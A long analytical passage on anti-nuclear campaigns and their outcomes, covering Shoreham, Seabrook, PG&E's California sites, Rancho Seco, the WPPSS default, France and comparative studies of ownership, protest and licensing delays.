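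LILCO had also argued that the county caused much of its own loss by delaying the plant. Weinstein rejected this defence because the First Amendment protected the county's conduct.

Four days after Weinstein threw out the county's verdict against LILCO, the company reached a tentative settlement with its other customers. It agreed to cut their bills by $390 million over ten years and to pay up to $10 million in legal fees. The $400 million settlement was worth less than it appeared, because nearly half of the bill reductions came in the last three years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the reductions were worth about $214 million in 1989, or a little over $200 per customer.

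An expert for the customers warned that seeking larger payments from LILCO could backfire. The company's lenders would be alarmed and charge it higher interest, which the state commission would normally let it pass on in its rates. Weinstein (1989), in *County of Suffolk v. Long Island Lighting Co*, accepted this argument, calling it the "boomerang effect". This is a general problem with punishing a regulated monopoly, because its customers may end up paying the penalty.

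Money wasn't the main point for many of the plaintiffs. Weinstein wrote that if their case had one overriding theme, it was that Shoreham must close. Most of the original customer plaintiffs would be satisfied with the settlement only if the plant closed. Weinstein also found "elements of xenophobia and hysteria" in the dispute, along with a healthier desire among citizens to stand up for their beliefs.

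### The sale for one dollar

In 1988, Cuomo and LILCO announced a deal to close the plant, but critics attacked it as too expensive for customers. They signed a revised agreement on 28 February 1989, the day after the racketeering settlement became final between the parties. LILCO would sell Shoreham to the Long Island Power Authority for one dollar and would not run it even if the NRC granted a licence. In return, the state would let the company recover most of the plant's cost from its customers. The NRC issued the full licence on 20 April, and LILCO's shareholders approved the deal in June. Opponents later challenged the agreement in New York's courts and lost.

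Matthew Cordaro, a former LILCO vice president who had run its emergency planning, called it a "sweetheart deal" that the company could not refuse. Kessel, from the other side, agrees it was too generous. He says shareholders bore close to $2 billion of the cost and should have paid more.

The authority added a 3 per cent surcharge to electricity bills for 30 years, but customers paid more than this for Shoreham. In 1998 it bought LILCO's electricity network and took on the remaining Shoreham debt. By 2009, according to Bolger and Twarowski, 16 per cent of each bill went towards the authority's $7 billion debt, half of which came from Shoreham. That suggests customers were paying about 8 per cent of their bills for a plant that had closed 20 years earlier. However, as a public body, the authority could borrow more cheaply than LILCO and paid no dividends.

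The local school district lost its main taxpayer. Shoreham had provided about $32 million of the district's roughly $40 million budget, according to a teacher there. Cordaro also lists air pollution among the harms of giving up the plant.

### Why the same refusal failed at Seabrook

New Hampshire wrote an evacuation plan for its side of Seabrook's emergency zone, but Massachusetts and the affected towns there refused to write one for theirs, so the plant's owners wrote it.

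Opponents contested both plans, and the licensing board ruled on 26 disputed points about New Hampshire's plan and 62 about the owners' plan and a 1988 exercise. Massachusetts also offered four expert witnesses on how much radiation summer crowds on the nearby beaches might receive in various accidents. The board refused to hear them, and the commissioners agreed that a plan's adequacy depended on the sixteen standards rather than on predictions about particular accidents. An appeal board later sent four issues back for more work, including how to shelter people on the beaches, but the NRC decided that they were not serious enough to delay the licence and issued it in full in March 1990. As Buckley recounts, his court declined to suspend the licence and in 1991 rejected the challenges to it.

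| | Shoreham | Seabrook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who refused to plan | Suffolk County and New York State | Massachusetts and its affected towns |
| Who planned instead | LILCO | New Hampshire and the plant's owners |
| Full NRC licence | April 1989 | March 1990 |
| State that set the main owner's prices | New York | New Hampshire |
| Could the main owner charge customers for an abandoned reactor? | Yes, under the 1989 agreement | No, under New Hampshire's 1979 law |
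| Outcome | Closed | Opened |

The refusal failed in both places if judged only by what the NRC did. It caused delay, which is expensive for the owner of a finished reactor. But delay alone doesn't persuade a company to give up, because an owner that has already paid for the reactor and expects a licence has good reason to wait.

New York refused to plan for an evacuation around Shoreham, but it could also pay LILCO to close the plant, which was the important difference from Seabrook. The state regulated LILCO's prices, so it could promise that customers would cover most of the loss. It had also created an authority with the power to buy the plant or the whole company. Massachusetts could withhold its police from an evacuation around Seabrook, but it had no control over what the plant's main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH), charged its customers in New Hampshire.

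New York closed Shoreham by making customers pay for the plant. New Hampshire's law on construction charges instead gave PSNH a reason to open Seabrook, because the company could recover the plant's cost from its customers only by opening it.

Two cases can't prove this explanation, because the plants differed in other ways. LILCO owned Shoreham alone, while Seabrook had many owners in several states, and PSNH was already bankrupt when the NRC made its decision. But the explanation fits Kessel's view that Shoreham "would have operated commercially" if the state had not made a deal with LILCO.

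### "LILCO lost more than we won"

Peter Maniscalco, one of the best-known protesters, was camping in his car a block from the plant when he heard that it would close. "I think LILCO lost more than we won," he told Bolger and Twarowski twenty years later, adding that the protesters' job was to keep the issue alive long enough for the company to "do themselves in".

Plenty of evidence supports his view. LILCO ran far over budget well before the county turned against it. It then handled the hurricane badly, and a jury found that it had lied to regulators, although the verdict didn't stand. A company with a cheaper plant and a better reputation might have kept the county's cooperation, or at least made it harder to win support for a public takeover. Maniscalco also had no obvious reason to play down his own side's achievement.

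But LILCO's mistakes closed the plant only because five years passed between the end of construction and the full licence. If the county had completed the emergency plan it agreed to write in 1981, LILCO might well have been running Shoreham before the hurricane arrived. Kessel thinks the plant would probably still be operating if the county legislature hadn't taken a strong stance. To the extent that campaigners changed who sat in that legislature, they deserve much of the credit, though it's hard to separate their influence from fear after Three Mile Island and anger about bills. The mass protest of 1979 seems to have mattered less, since the county still signed its agreement with LILCO two years later.

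The protesters' victory also depended on their willingness to accept unfavorable financial terms. When the 1989 deal came up at a meeting in Stony Brook, some wanted to keep fighting because LILCO would survive and customers would pay. Dawidziak remembers Maniscalco answering that he had joined the fight to stop the plant, not to put LILCO out of business. Those at the meeting agreed to support the deal.

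## Comparing cases: private, municipal and state-owned reactors

The main owners of Seabrook and Shoreham were both private companies, so those campaigns can't show whether private ownership made reactors vulnerable. If it did, reactors owned by cities or national governments should have survived similar opposition more often. The argument that campaigns against companies are a closer precedent for AI advocacy than campaigns against governments depends partly on whether private ownership mattered in this way.

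Comparing countries can't by itself show whether ownership affected the results. France combined state ownership with the centralised licensing that Piazza and Perretti describe, so either could have caused a difference between American and French results. It helps to look also at publicly owned American reactors, which needed the same federal licences as private ones, and at a private company that lost one fight and won another.

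### Pacific Gas and Electric at Bodega Bay and Diablo Canyon

In 1958 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), an investor-owned utility in northern California, announced plans for a reactor at Bodega Bay, a fishing village north of San Francisco. The opponents included ranchers, students, musicians and a marine biologist. They first objected that the plant would spoil the coast, and later that it would be unsafe. According to Piazza and Perretti, their association had grown from about a dozen people to nearly 2,000 by 1963, on a budget of $10,000.

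The site was close to the San Andreas fault, and geologists found a smaller fault in the pit that PG&E had dug for the reactor. In October 1964 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) called the site unsuitable, although the agency's outside advisers thought the plant could be safe there. PG&E cancelled the plant within days. The opponents had kept raising the earthquake risk, but they needed a federal agency to agree with them to stop the plant.

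The city-owned Los Angeles Department of Water and Power also failed to build a reactor it wanted at nearby Malibu. Residents raised the earthquake danger, and an AEC licensing board demanded a stronger design. The city gave up the project around 1970.

PG&E next chose the Nipomo Dunes, farther south, which the Sierra Club, California's best-known conservation group, wanted to protect. In 1966 the club's board agreed to accept a reactor at nearby Diablo Canyon if PG&E spared the dunes, and the members upheld the bargain in a vote the next year. David Brower, the club's executive director, opposed it. The dispute helped force him out in 1969, and he founded Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against nuclear power. The bargain saved the dunes, but it also gave PG&E a site that the club had promised not to fight. The company could make this offer because many members objected to the location,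 not to reactors.

PG&E had started building at Diablo Canyon when geologists reported a large fault about three miles offshore. This time the company strengthened the plant instead of abandoning it. The Abalone Alliance, a Californian group modelled on the Clamshell Alliance, organised the protests. Waging Nonviolence reports that more than 500 people risked arrest in 1978 and more than 25,000 attended a rally in 1979. In September 1981 the Alliance blockaded the plant for two weeks, and police arrested about 1,900 people, several hundred more than at Seabrook in 1977.

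During the blockade, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a licence for low-power tests. Days later, a PG&E engineer found that the company had used the wrong drawings for some of the earthquake supports. The NRC suspended the licence that November, and the plant didn't begin commercial operation until 1985. Using the wrong drawings therefore delayed the plant much longer than the blockade did.

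Bodega Bay and Diablo Canyon had the same private owner, PG&E, and a similar earthquake problem. The biggest difference was probably timing. PG&E had dug little more than a hole at Bodega Bay when a fault was discovered there, but it had a partly built plant to protect when one was discovered near Diablo Canyon.

### California's moratorium and the 1983 ruling

While PG&E was finishing Diablo Canyon, state law prevented it from starting another reactor. California's legislature had passed a moratorium in 1976, the same year voters rejected Proposition 15, which would have limited nuclear power more strictly. The moratorium would last until the state energy commission found that the federal government had approved a way to dispose of nuclear waste, and the legislature could overrule that finding.

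PG&E and Southern California Edison sued over California's nuclear laws in 1978. The trial court found that the laws made further investment in reactors "an unreasonable risk", and that the utilities would revive their plans if the laws were overturned. PG&E had spent at least $10 million on one project before notifying the state that it intended to apply. But the utilities also told the U.S. Supreme Court that they wouldn't build in California again unless judges struck down most of the state's certification system, so it is hard to say how many reactors the moratorium alone stopped.

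The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium in 1983. According to Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983), the decision surprised many observers because the justices deferred to federal nuclear regulators in two other cases that term.

The utilities had some grounds for calling the moratorium a safety rule, because it had grown out of Proposition 15, which was partly about safety, and the state's public utility commission could already reject a reactor that cost too much. The Court answered that the legislature could make the same economic judgement for all new plants at once. It accepted the state's economic explanation and declined to look for a hidden motive. An NRC licence established that a plant was safe enough to build but did not settle whether building it was wise. The Court also noted that in 1982 Congress had considered declaring California's waste condition satisfied,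 but dropped the clause.

The ruling let states refuse reactors only on economic grounds, so opponents had an incentive to talk about costs even if their main worry was radiation. Two of the nine justices agreed with the result but thought states should also be free to refuse reactors for safety reasons.

The Court's reasoning didn't depend on who owned the plant. According to *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001), six states had adopted moratoriums by the early 1980s.

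### Sacramento votes to close Rancho Seco

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a public body with an elected board, opened the Rancho Seco reactor in 1974. Hutchinson's *Locals force nuclear power plant to close* reports more than 100 unplanned shutdowns, and an accident in 1985 kept the plant closed until April 1988. The utility's own account, *The Sacramento power utility experience in solar*, adds that electricity rates doubled in the three years before the reactor closed for good.

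In 1986 opponents founded Sacramentans for Safe Energy to get a closure measure onto the ballot. Sabey, who interviewed a participant for a law journal, explains that the group argued about money because it didn't expect worries about safety to win over a majority. That was unusual for a finished plant, because most people assumed that once a utility had paid for a reactor, running it was cheaper than closing it.

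On 6 June 1989, Sacramento voted 53.4 to 46.6 per cent against keeping the reactor open, on a turnout of about 40 per cent, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Sacramento Voters Shut Down Nuclear Plant*. The nuclear industry had spent $580,000 on the campaign to save it. The vote wasn't binding, but most board members had promised to respect it, and the utility shut the reactor down the next day. According to CapRadio's *Thirty Years After Sacramento Voted To Shut It Down* (2019), this was the first time an American community had closed a nuclear plant by public vote.

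Public ownership made it easier to close Rancho Seco. The utility's board had to win elections, and there were no shareholders to compensate. Customers would have to repay the money already spent on the plant whether it ran or not, so they only had to decide whether its future electricity would cost more than the alternatives, which included surplus power from neighbouring utilities. At Shoreham, by contrast, New York had to negotiate with a private company and let it recover most of its investment.

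But public votes usually favoured the reactor. *Ranch Seco* (1989), an article in the trade journal *Energy Economist*, counts fifteen earlier American referendums that opponents of nuclear power lost. It suggests that Sacramento, whose utility had an unusually poor operating record, may have been a special case.

### The Washington bond default

The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS, pronounced "Whoops") was a consortium of publicly owned utilities. It began building five reactors in Washington State in the 1970s and finished one. It sold $2.25 billion of bonds on behalf of 88 utilities in the region to pay for two of the others, numbers 4 and 5. The utilities promised to cover the debt even if the reactors never ran.

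Costs rose far beyond the estimates, and the consortium stopped work on both reactors in 1981 for lack of money. That November voters approved Initiative 394, which required voters' consent before the sale of bonds for a major public energy project, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 394, Voter Approval for Energy Project Bonds Measure (1981)*. The campaign for the initiative called itself Don't Bankrupt Washington. The consortium cancelled the two reactors in January 1982.

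The initiative can't have caused the original shortage of money, because work had stopped before the vote. A federal appeals court later held that the state couldn't apply it to the consortium's other three reactors, because that would break promises to existing bondholders. The vote mattered more as a sign that customers would resist further borrowing.

In April 1983 officials and utilities reached a tentative plan to avoid default, but the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983) described final approval as unlikely. That June the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utility districts and electric cooperatives had never had the legal power to guarantee bonds for plants they wouldn't own, with no assurance of getting electricity. The utilities stopped paying in August, and the consortium defaulted. *Financial History* (2022) describes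 the default as the largest U.S. municipal bond default up to that time.

Public ownership didn't protect these reactors from investors' fears or customers' anger. Something similar happened to Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the private company behind Seabrook. In both states the law stopped a utility from charging customers for a reactor that wasn't running, and left the people who had financed it exposed to the loss. The Washington consortium survived, though, and still supplies electricity to more than 1.5 million customers under the name Energy Northwest (Martorelli, 2022).

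### France

France comes closest to supporting the idea that state ownership protects reactors. After the Second World War, its government created the national electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), from many private firms. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government decided to speed up reactor construction. Delmas and Heiman report that EDF launched 18 large reactors in 1974 and 1975, all of which were supplying electricity by 1985. France had cancelled only two reactors by the time they wrote, while American utilities cancelled 134 between 1970 and 1989.

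This was despite a fall in French public support for nuclear power, from 74 per cent in 1974 to 47 per cent in 1978. In the summer of 1977, a demonstration against an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville, in the south-east, left one person dead and about 100 injured, but EDF and its partners still finished the reactor.

Delmas and Heiman attribute the difference mostly to political institutions. French ministries set nuclear policy with little debate in parliament. The licensing process included a public inquiry, but an official appointed by the central government only collected written comments. Unlike American intervenors, opponents couldn't question EDF's witnesses. EDF often held the inquiry before it applied for a licence, so it could compare several sites and choose the one with the least resistance. The government never refused a licence. Courts twice suspended construction, at Flamanville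 and Belleville, but France's highest administrative court let work resume within three to six months.

France had both these institutions and state ownership, so their effects are hard to separate. Delmas and Heiman cite an estimate that interest during construction would cost 42 per cent less per unit of capacity in France than in the United States. They attribute this largely to delays in America, where the average reactor ran about 39 months late between 1974 and 1984, compared with 5.5 months in France. But lenders may also have charged EDF less because the government backed it.

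State ownership left French reactors dependent on national politics. In 1981 the new president, François Mitterrand, cancelled a plant planned for Plogoff, in Brittany, where residents had persistently resisted it. The government closed the Creys-Malville reactor in the late 1990s, after the Greens joined the coalition. Opponents therefore had a chance of success when a government needed their votes, but few opportunities between elections.

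State control didn't guarantee competent construction either. EDF took 17 years to connect its newest reactor, Flamanville 3, to the grid. ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) gives EDF's cost figure as €13.2 billion and the national auditors' as €23.7 billion. It blames an overcomplicated design, poor organisation and lost industrial skills.

### Kitschelt's four countries

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt tried to explain such differences more systematically. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared the movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He asked how easily outsiders could get their demands into policymaking, and how well a government could carry out its policy once it had decided on one. The four countries represent the four possible combinations:

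| | Government can carry out its policy | Government struggles to carry out its policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Open to outsiders** | Sweden: parties took up the issue, and a 1980 referendum led to a planned phase-out | United States: hearings, lawsuits and state action delayed reactors |
| **Closed to outsiders** | France: large protests, but little change in the programme | West Germany: site occupations and lawsuits led to stalemate |

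Kitschelt argues that a government's openness mainly affects how people protest. They lobby and litigate where officials will listen, and are more likely to occupy sites where officials won't. A government's ability to carry out its policies affects whether opponents can obstruct them. Ownership enters his account only indirectly, because control over business is one of several things that make a government effective.

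Kitschelt also argued against a rival explanation based on the energy industry. In this view, France protected nuclear power because it lacked strong oil companies, while the United States could leave its energy firms to manage without protection. He pointed out that Sweden and West Germany also had fairly weak energy industries, yet both retreated from their nuclear plans.

He didn't think American opponents owed much to outright victories in court. He noted that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. If the courts helped, it was mainly by causing delay.

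The main criticism of Kitschelt's scheme is that it leaves out too much. Rucht's *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), which compares three of the same countries, calls this approach "too simplistic" to explain how varied the movements and their tactics were. In *States and Anti-Nuclear Movements*, a book on eight Western European countries, Flam similarly argues that state structure can't explain the results without a closer look at how governments and movements responded to each other.

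Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* contains the fullest test. He objects that most studies rely on four countries or fewer, usually the same ones, and ignore public opinion and splits among politicians. He compared 18 countries by the share of their planned or existing reactors that opponents had stopped before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. He scored each country's political openness on six features, including federalism, referendums and the strength of the courts.

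Across all 18 countries, Kolb found no significant relationship between political openness and the opponents' success. Much of this result comes from Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which never built a commercial reactor even though most of them had fairly closed political systems. When Kolb removed these four, openness did predict success. He argues that a government with no reactors has little to lose by giving way. Once it has spent heavily, opponents usually have to obstruct it, and they need courts, local governments or referendums to do so. PG&E's decisions at Bodega Bay and Diablo Canyon fit the same pattern.

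Disagreement among politicians was the strongest predictor in both versions of Kolb's test, and the size of the movement made no significant difference. Kolb also cites an earlier comparative study that found no effect from the degree of state involvement in the electricity industry. That finding is the most direct evidence here against ownership as a general explanation. But all these studies cover few countries, and Kolb's results are simple correlations between factors that often occur together.

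Public opinion, one of the factors Kolb adds, may itself depend on institutions. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, by Koopmans and Duyvendak, examines the response to Chernobyl, whose fallout reached much of Europe. Officials in the German town of Kehl told children not to play on the grass, while officials across the Rhine in Strasbourg declared lettuces harmless. Protest surged in West Germany but barely changed in France, where the movement had been marginal since 1981. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that movements persuade more people where they already have some chance of blocking reactors. If they are right, hostile public opinion is partly a result of open institutions, and Kitschelt's scheme explains more than Kolb allows.

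### Ownership, veto points and votes

Private ownership alone predicts little about whether a reactor survived:

| Project | Owner | Result | Decisive step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bodega Bay | Private company | Cancelled, 1964 | Federal staff called the site unsuitable |
| Diablo Canyon | Private company | Opened, 1985 | The NRC granted a licence |
| Rancho Seco | Municipal utility | Closed, 1989 | Local voters rejected it |
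| Washington 4 and 5 | Publicly owned utilities | Cancelled, 1982 | The consortium ran out of money |
| French programme | State company | Mostly built | The government kept its policy |
| Zwentendorf, Austria | Publicly owned utilities | Completed but never opened | National voters rejected it, 1978 |

Austria is the clearest evidence that state ownership doesn't protect a reactor from its opponents. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* reports that public utilities had already finished the plant when a referendum blocked it by a margin of about 1 per cent.

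Ownership still affected what opponents could do. A state commission could refuse to let a private utility recover its costs. Louisiana's regulators, for example, ruled that a private company had been imprudent to spend $1.4 billion on its River Bend reactor. Delmas and Heiman note that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1992. A publicly owned utility had no shareholders to absorb such a loss, but its customers could often vote for the people who ran it.

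Outside bodies could block a reactor regardless of who owned it. California's moratorium could stop a new reactor whether a city or a company wanted to build it, and all American owners needed federal licences. Public votes also stopped some municipal and state-owned reactors, though American voters usually voted in favour of the reactor. It is more useful for a campaigner to know which outside body can stop a project, and whether it has reason to, than to know that the owner is private.

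These cases can't show how much each cause mattered, because they are few and were chosen for contrast, not to represent all reactors. A better test would compare cancellation rates for all American reactors by type of owner, adjusting for age and cost. One rough comparison suggests that the difference between types of owner might be small. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority cancelled eight of its 17 planned reactors between 1982 and 1984, a rate close to the national one.

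## Statistical studies of licensing interventions and protests

Several researchers have tried to measure what opponents of nuclear power achieved across many reactors. Studies of licensing hearings suggest that some interventions were associated with long delays and higher costs, even though intervenors lost most of their arguments. Studies of protests have found links between protests and both utilities' profits and later protests, but have not settled whether protesters caused companies to cancel reactors.

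### Calvert Cliffs and Vermont Yankee

The courts partly determined what intervenors could win in a hearing. A new law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had told its licensing boards that they could ignore most of those effects unless a party to the hearing raised them. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of the Calvert Cliffs Coordinating Committee, which had intervened against a nuclear plant in Maryland, and held that the AEC had to examine those effects in every case.

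In *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, Cohen describes the backlog that followed when the AEC suddenly had to review plants that were already running or under construction as well as those awaiting permits. In 1972, because of the backlog and fears of power shortages, Congress let the agency issue temporary operating licences without an environmental review for about a year.

The ruling also gave intervenors more to argue about. In the case of Nine Mile Point 2, a reactor in New York State, the Environmental Defense Fund argued that the new law required the AEC to consider the need for the plant's electricity and whether conservation could replace it. The licensing board refused to consider conservation. The AEC overruled the board because it expected that a court would otherwise do so. The board then approved the reactor, reasoning that the utility could use it to replace older plants if demand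 fell short. Shortly afterwards, the utility postponed construction by a year because demand was lower than expected.

In 1976 the same appeals court decided that regulators had not dealt properly with nuclear waste in their environmental reviews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing permits and licences for three months while it revised its approach. This held up plants that no private group had contested, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority's Hartsville reactors. Their construction permit took 32 months, and Congress's auditors concluded that about seven of those were unnecessary. They attributed about three months to the suspension and more to the NRC's own slowness, with some overlap. For example, the notice announcing the hearing took 33 days to appear in the official gazette, but the auditors thought a week was enough.

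The Supreme Court overturned the appeals court in *Vermont Yankee* (1978). It held that judges could not make an agency follow more procedures than the law required. It also held that intervenors who wanted the NRC to consider an alternative such as conservation had to explain their case clearly enough for the agency to respond. Intervenors kept the environmental reviews they had won in 1971 but would now find it harder to overturn a licence by arguing that the NRC should have held a fuller hearing.

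### What intervenors won in the hearings

In her doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, Cohen (1979) studied 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. She sorted the issues opponents raised into types and recorded how the licensing boards dealt with the most important issue of each type. The table shows the results for major intervenors, meaning well-funded groups with lawyers.

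| Result | Number of issues |
| --- | --- |
| The board rejected the intervenors' case, sometimes after extra hearings | 41 |
| The board ruled the issue outside the scope of the hearing | 35 |
| Intervenors won some procedural points and lost others | 13 |
| The board ordered monitoring or tests | 7 |
| The board granted a minor change | 4 |
| The parties or a court settled the issue elsewhere | 4 |
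| Intervenors won a major change | 4 |

Two of the four major changes were the procedural victories at Calvert Cliffs and Nine Mile Point, which changed neither plant's design. In the other two, intervenors forced the company to build cooling towers. Cohen concludes that intervenors were "incapable of forcing any major changes in plant design" through these hearings. That seems slightly too strong, since a cooling tower is a large addition to a plant, but two successes in 108 attempts is still a poor record.

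Cohen acknowledges that a count of wins leaves out some of what the hearings achieved. Many intervenors argued about emergency core cooling, the system meant to flood an overheating reactor with water. They lost those arguments in individual cases but contributed to new rules that covered every commercial plant. Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, shut down its Indian Point 1 reactor rather than pay for a new cooling system.

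### How long the delays were

Using her simplest model, Cohen estimated that a case with a major intervenor took about 12 months longer than other cases filed in the same year. She then asked whether the delay came from the intervenors' presence or from what they argued about. In her article, she repeated the analysis with a slightly different model. The table gives both sets of estimates, with standard errors in brackets. Chance could easily explain any estimate smaller than about twice its standard error.

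| Issue that intervenors raised | Extra months, thesis | Extra months, article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious accidents and earthquakes | 18.3 (5.8) | 11.2 (3.5) |
| Quality control, evacuation and security plans | 12.4 (4.3) | 7.1 (3.2) |
| Form and scope of the environmental review | 6.9 (4.0) | 6.4 (3.4) |
| Cooling systems and other environmental harm | −4.0 (4.1) | −2.2 (2.9) |
| Safety in normal operation | −1.0 (4.0) | 0.5 (3.3) |
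| Procedural complaints | −1.0 (3.7) | −3.7 (2.9) |

Procedural complaints came up in 94 per cent of the cases with major intervenors, but they were not associated with longer cases. This suggests that legal manoeuvres were not the main cause of delay, although defenders of nuclear power often accused intervenors of using them to stall.

The longest delays were associated with arguments about serious accidents, although the boards ruled every one of those arguments outside the scope of the hearing, usually because the intervenor was attacking an NRC regulation, which the hearing rules did not allow. Cohen thinks the delays occurred because the boards let people discuss accidents before making that ruling, the regulators were unsure of the answers themselves, and the staff reviewed the plant more carefully once someone had raised the subject. If she is right, intervenors could delay a plant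 by a year or more by raising the risk of accidents, even though the boards were certain to reject the argument.

Individual cases support her view that opposition alone did not slow licensing. Of four applications from 1972 that she describes, Grand Gulf in Mississippi was uncontested and got its permit in 22 months. Beaver Valley 2 in Pennsylvania took 18 months, even though intervenors contested it, mostly over low-level radiation. Nine Mile Point 2 took about two years despite the fight over conservation. Duke Power's Catawba plant was the slowest of the four at 35 months, and the rules on emergency cooling changed while its application was pending. Another reactor, Forked River in New Jersey, had no intervenors but waited 37 months, mainly because regulators took 26 months to assemble a licensing board.

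But the figures don't establish that intervenors caused the delays, because plants that were harder to license may also have drawn more objections. A company that wanted to build near a geological fault, for example, would have faced both arguments about earthquakes and a long staff review, and the review might have taken just as long if nobody had intervened. Cohen herself suspects that some of the applications challenged over quality control were deficient to begin with. Different types of issue also tended to come up in the same cases, which makes their effects hard to separate in a sample of fewer than 100 reactors.

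The year a company applied mattered at least as much as the issues. In the thesis, an application from 1971 took about 29 months longer than one from 1966 with the same issues. Cohen attributes this largely to the backlog after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, which would make the delay an indirect effect of a single intervention. That is plausible for applications from 1970 and 1971, but less so for the jump between 1967 and 1968, which she also attributes to the ruling. Companies that applied in 1968 waited 23 months on average, so most should have had their permits before the court ruled in July 1971. The NRC seems to have adapted eventually, since the average wait fell from nearly 38 months for applications filed in 1970 to about 25 for those filed in 1972 and 1973.

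### One author with two emphases

Cohen reached two seemingly opposed conclusions using the same sample of 116 reactors. Cohen wrote in the thesis that public participation had "a major impact on licensing and power plant costs", but in the article that delays were "due primarily to NRC uncertainties about reactor safety".

The claims are compatible because they concern different steps in the same process. Intervenors raised a question about accidents, and regulators took a long time over it because they didn't know the answer. The thesis already calls the NRC's inability to decide what level of risk was acceptable its "fundamental weakness". The article emphasizes this more, perhaps because Cohen finished it after the Three Mile Island accident, which she cites as confirmation that the industry did not fully understand its own technology.

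The article's estimate for accident issues is about seven months lower than the thesis's, probably partly because the thesis includes separate terms for cases with several issues, which overlap heavily with the accident cases. The standard errors are large enough that either estimate could be right.

Both works reach the same conclusion about policy. Congress was considering bills to shorten licensing by restricting what intervenors could raise. Cohen expected this to save little time, because boards were already refusing to rule on accident issues and delays still occurred. She also argued that the delays had some value if they made regulators examine safety more thoroughly, so a fair judgement of intervenors would have to weigh that benefit against the delay.

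### What a month cost

Cohen estimated the cost of delay by comparing the construction costs of plants that waited longer and less long for their permits. After adjusting for size, year and inflation, she found that each extra month went with a cost increase of about 0.8 per cent. She then multiplied this by the estimated delays:

| Issue | Delay | Increase in the plant's cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
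| Serious accidents and earthquakes | 18.3 months | 15.8% |
| Quality control, evacuation and security plans | 12.4 months | 10.4% |
| Any case with a major intervenor, on average | 12.2 months | 10.2% |
| Form and scope of the environmental review | 6.9 months | 5.6% |

In the introduction to her thesis, Cohen puts cost premiums at "up to 10 percent", but her estimate for accident issues is well above that. The figure in her conclusion, "more than 10 percent", fits the results better.

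The Congressional Budget Office's estimate was less than half as large. It put the cost of delay at $3.6 million a month, a figure Cohen cites in her article, or about a third of 1 per cent of a plant's construction cost. An 18-month delay would therefore add about $65 million, or 6 per cent. The office counted only interest and the cost of replacement electricity. Cohen's method should also pick up other costs, such as breaking contracts with suppliers and skilled workers, and the effect of any unrelated trouble that made the same plants both slow and expensive. Mooz, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, thought that the time a permit took was "probably not a significant determinant of plant costs".

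Cohen's estimate is too imprecise to settle this disagreement. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the monthly increase runs from less than 0.1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. For a delay of 18 months, that means a total increase of about 1 to 35 per cent, before allowing for error in the length of the delay.

The cost data were also poor. Companies had finished only about a third of the reactors, so Cohen had to rely on their forecasts for the rest, and she assumed that inflation would continue at 8 per cent a year. Her figure for Shoreham implies a total cost of about $700 million, an eighth of the final $5.6 billion. Errors like this would bias the result if companies were more optimistic about some kinds of plant than others.

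Cohen's analysis of delay has a more serious limitation for campaigners. It leaves out several reactors that companies later cancelled, so it can't show whether a long hearing made a company more likely to give up. It also covers only construction permits, but the most expensive delays at Seabrook and Shoreham came after the reactors were complete. By 1987, Seabrook's cost was rising by $50 million a month, nearly 14 times the Budget Office's figure, and inflation accounts for only a small part of the difference. Her results may therefore understate what a late intervention could cost a company.

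### Protests and the returns that regulators allowed

Protesters had no formal role in licensing cases, so any effect they had on a company would be less direct. One possibility was that protests influenced the state commissions that decided how much profit a utility could make. *Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain* (Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza, 2022) tested whether utilities that faced anti-nuclear protests were later allowed lower rates of return on their assets.

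The protesters wanted to stop reactors and mostly weren't asking about utilities' permitted returns. Fremeth and colleagues give three reasons why a protest might affect those returns anyway. Public controversy leads regulators to look more closely at a company, which makes them more likely to discover that it has broken rules. Regulators may also think less of a company that has become a target, especially if it already had a poor reputation. Finally, regulators may want to show the public that they are being tough, and they control the permitted return.

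The study found that protests were associated with lower returns afterwards. The effect was stronger where the state's political institutions were aligned with the protesters' goals and where regulators were sympathetic. This would help explain why the same kind of protest might hurt a utility in one state and barely affect one in another.

For a utility with a rate base of $1 billion, a cut of half a percentage point in the permitted return costs $5 million a year. A lower return also makes the company less attractive to the investors it needs for its next plant. The study didn't test whether any company cancelled a reactor for this reason.

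Large cost overruns on reactors could also explain the result, because they gave people a reason to protest and state commissions a reason to be strict. The Long Island Lighting Company is an example, since a state audit found gross mismanagement at Shoreham. To rule this out, a study would have to compare utilities whose projects had gone equally badly, which is difficult as commissions and protesters often knew more about a project than a researcher can find in the records.

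The relationship can't have held everywhere, either. Public Service Company of New Hampshire was the target of the most famous protests in the country, but in 1980 its state commission raised its permitted return to reflect the risk to investors from the new law on construction charges. The permitted return, which Fremeth and colleagues studied, can therefore rise when a utility's position gets worse.

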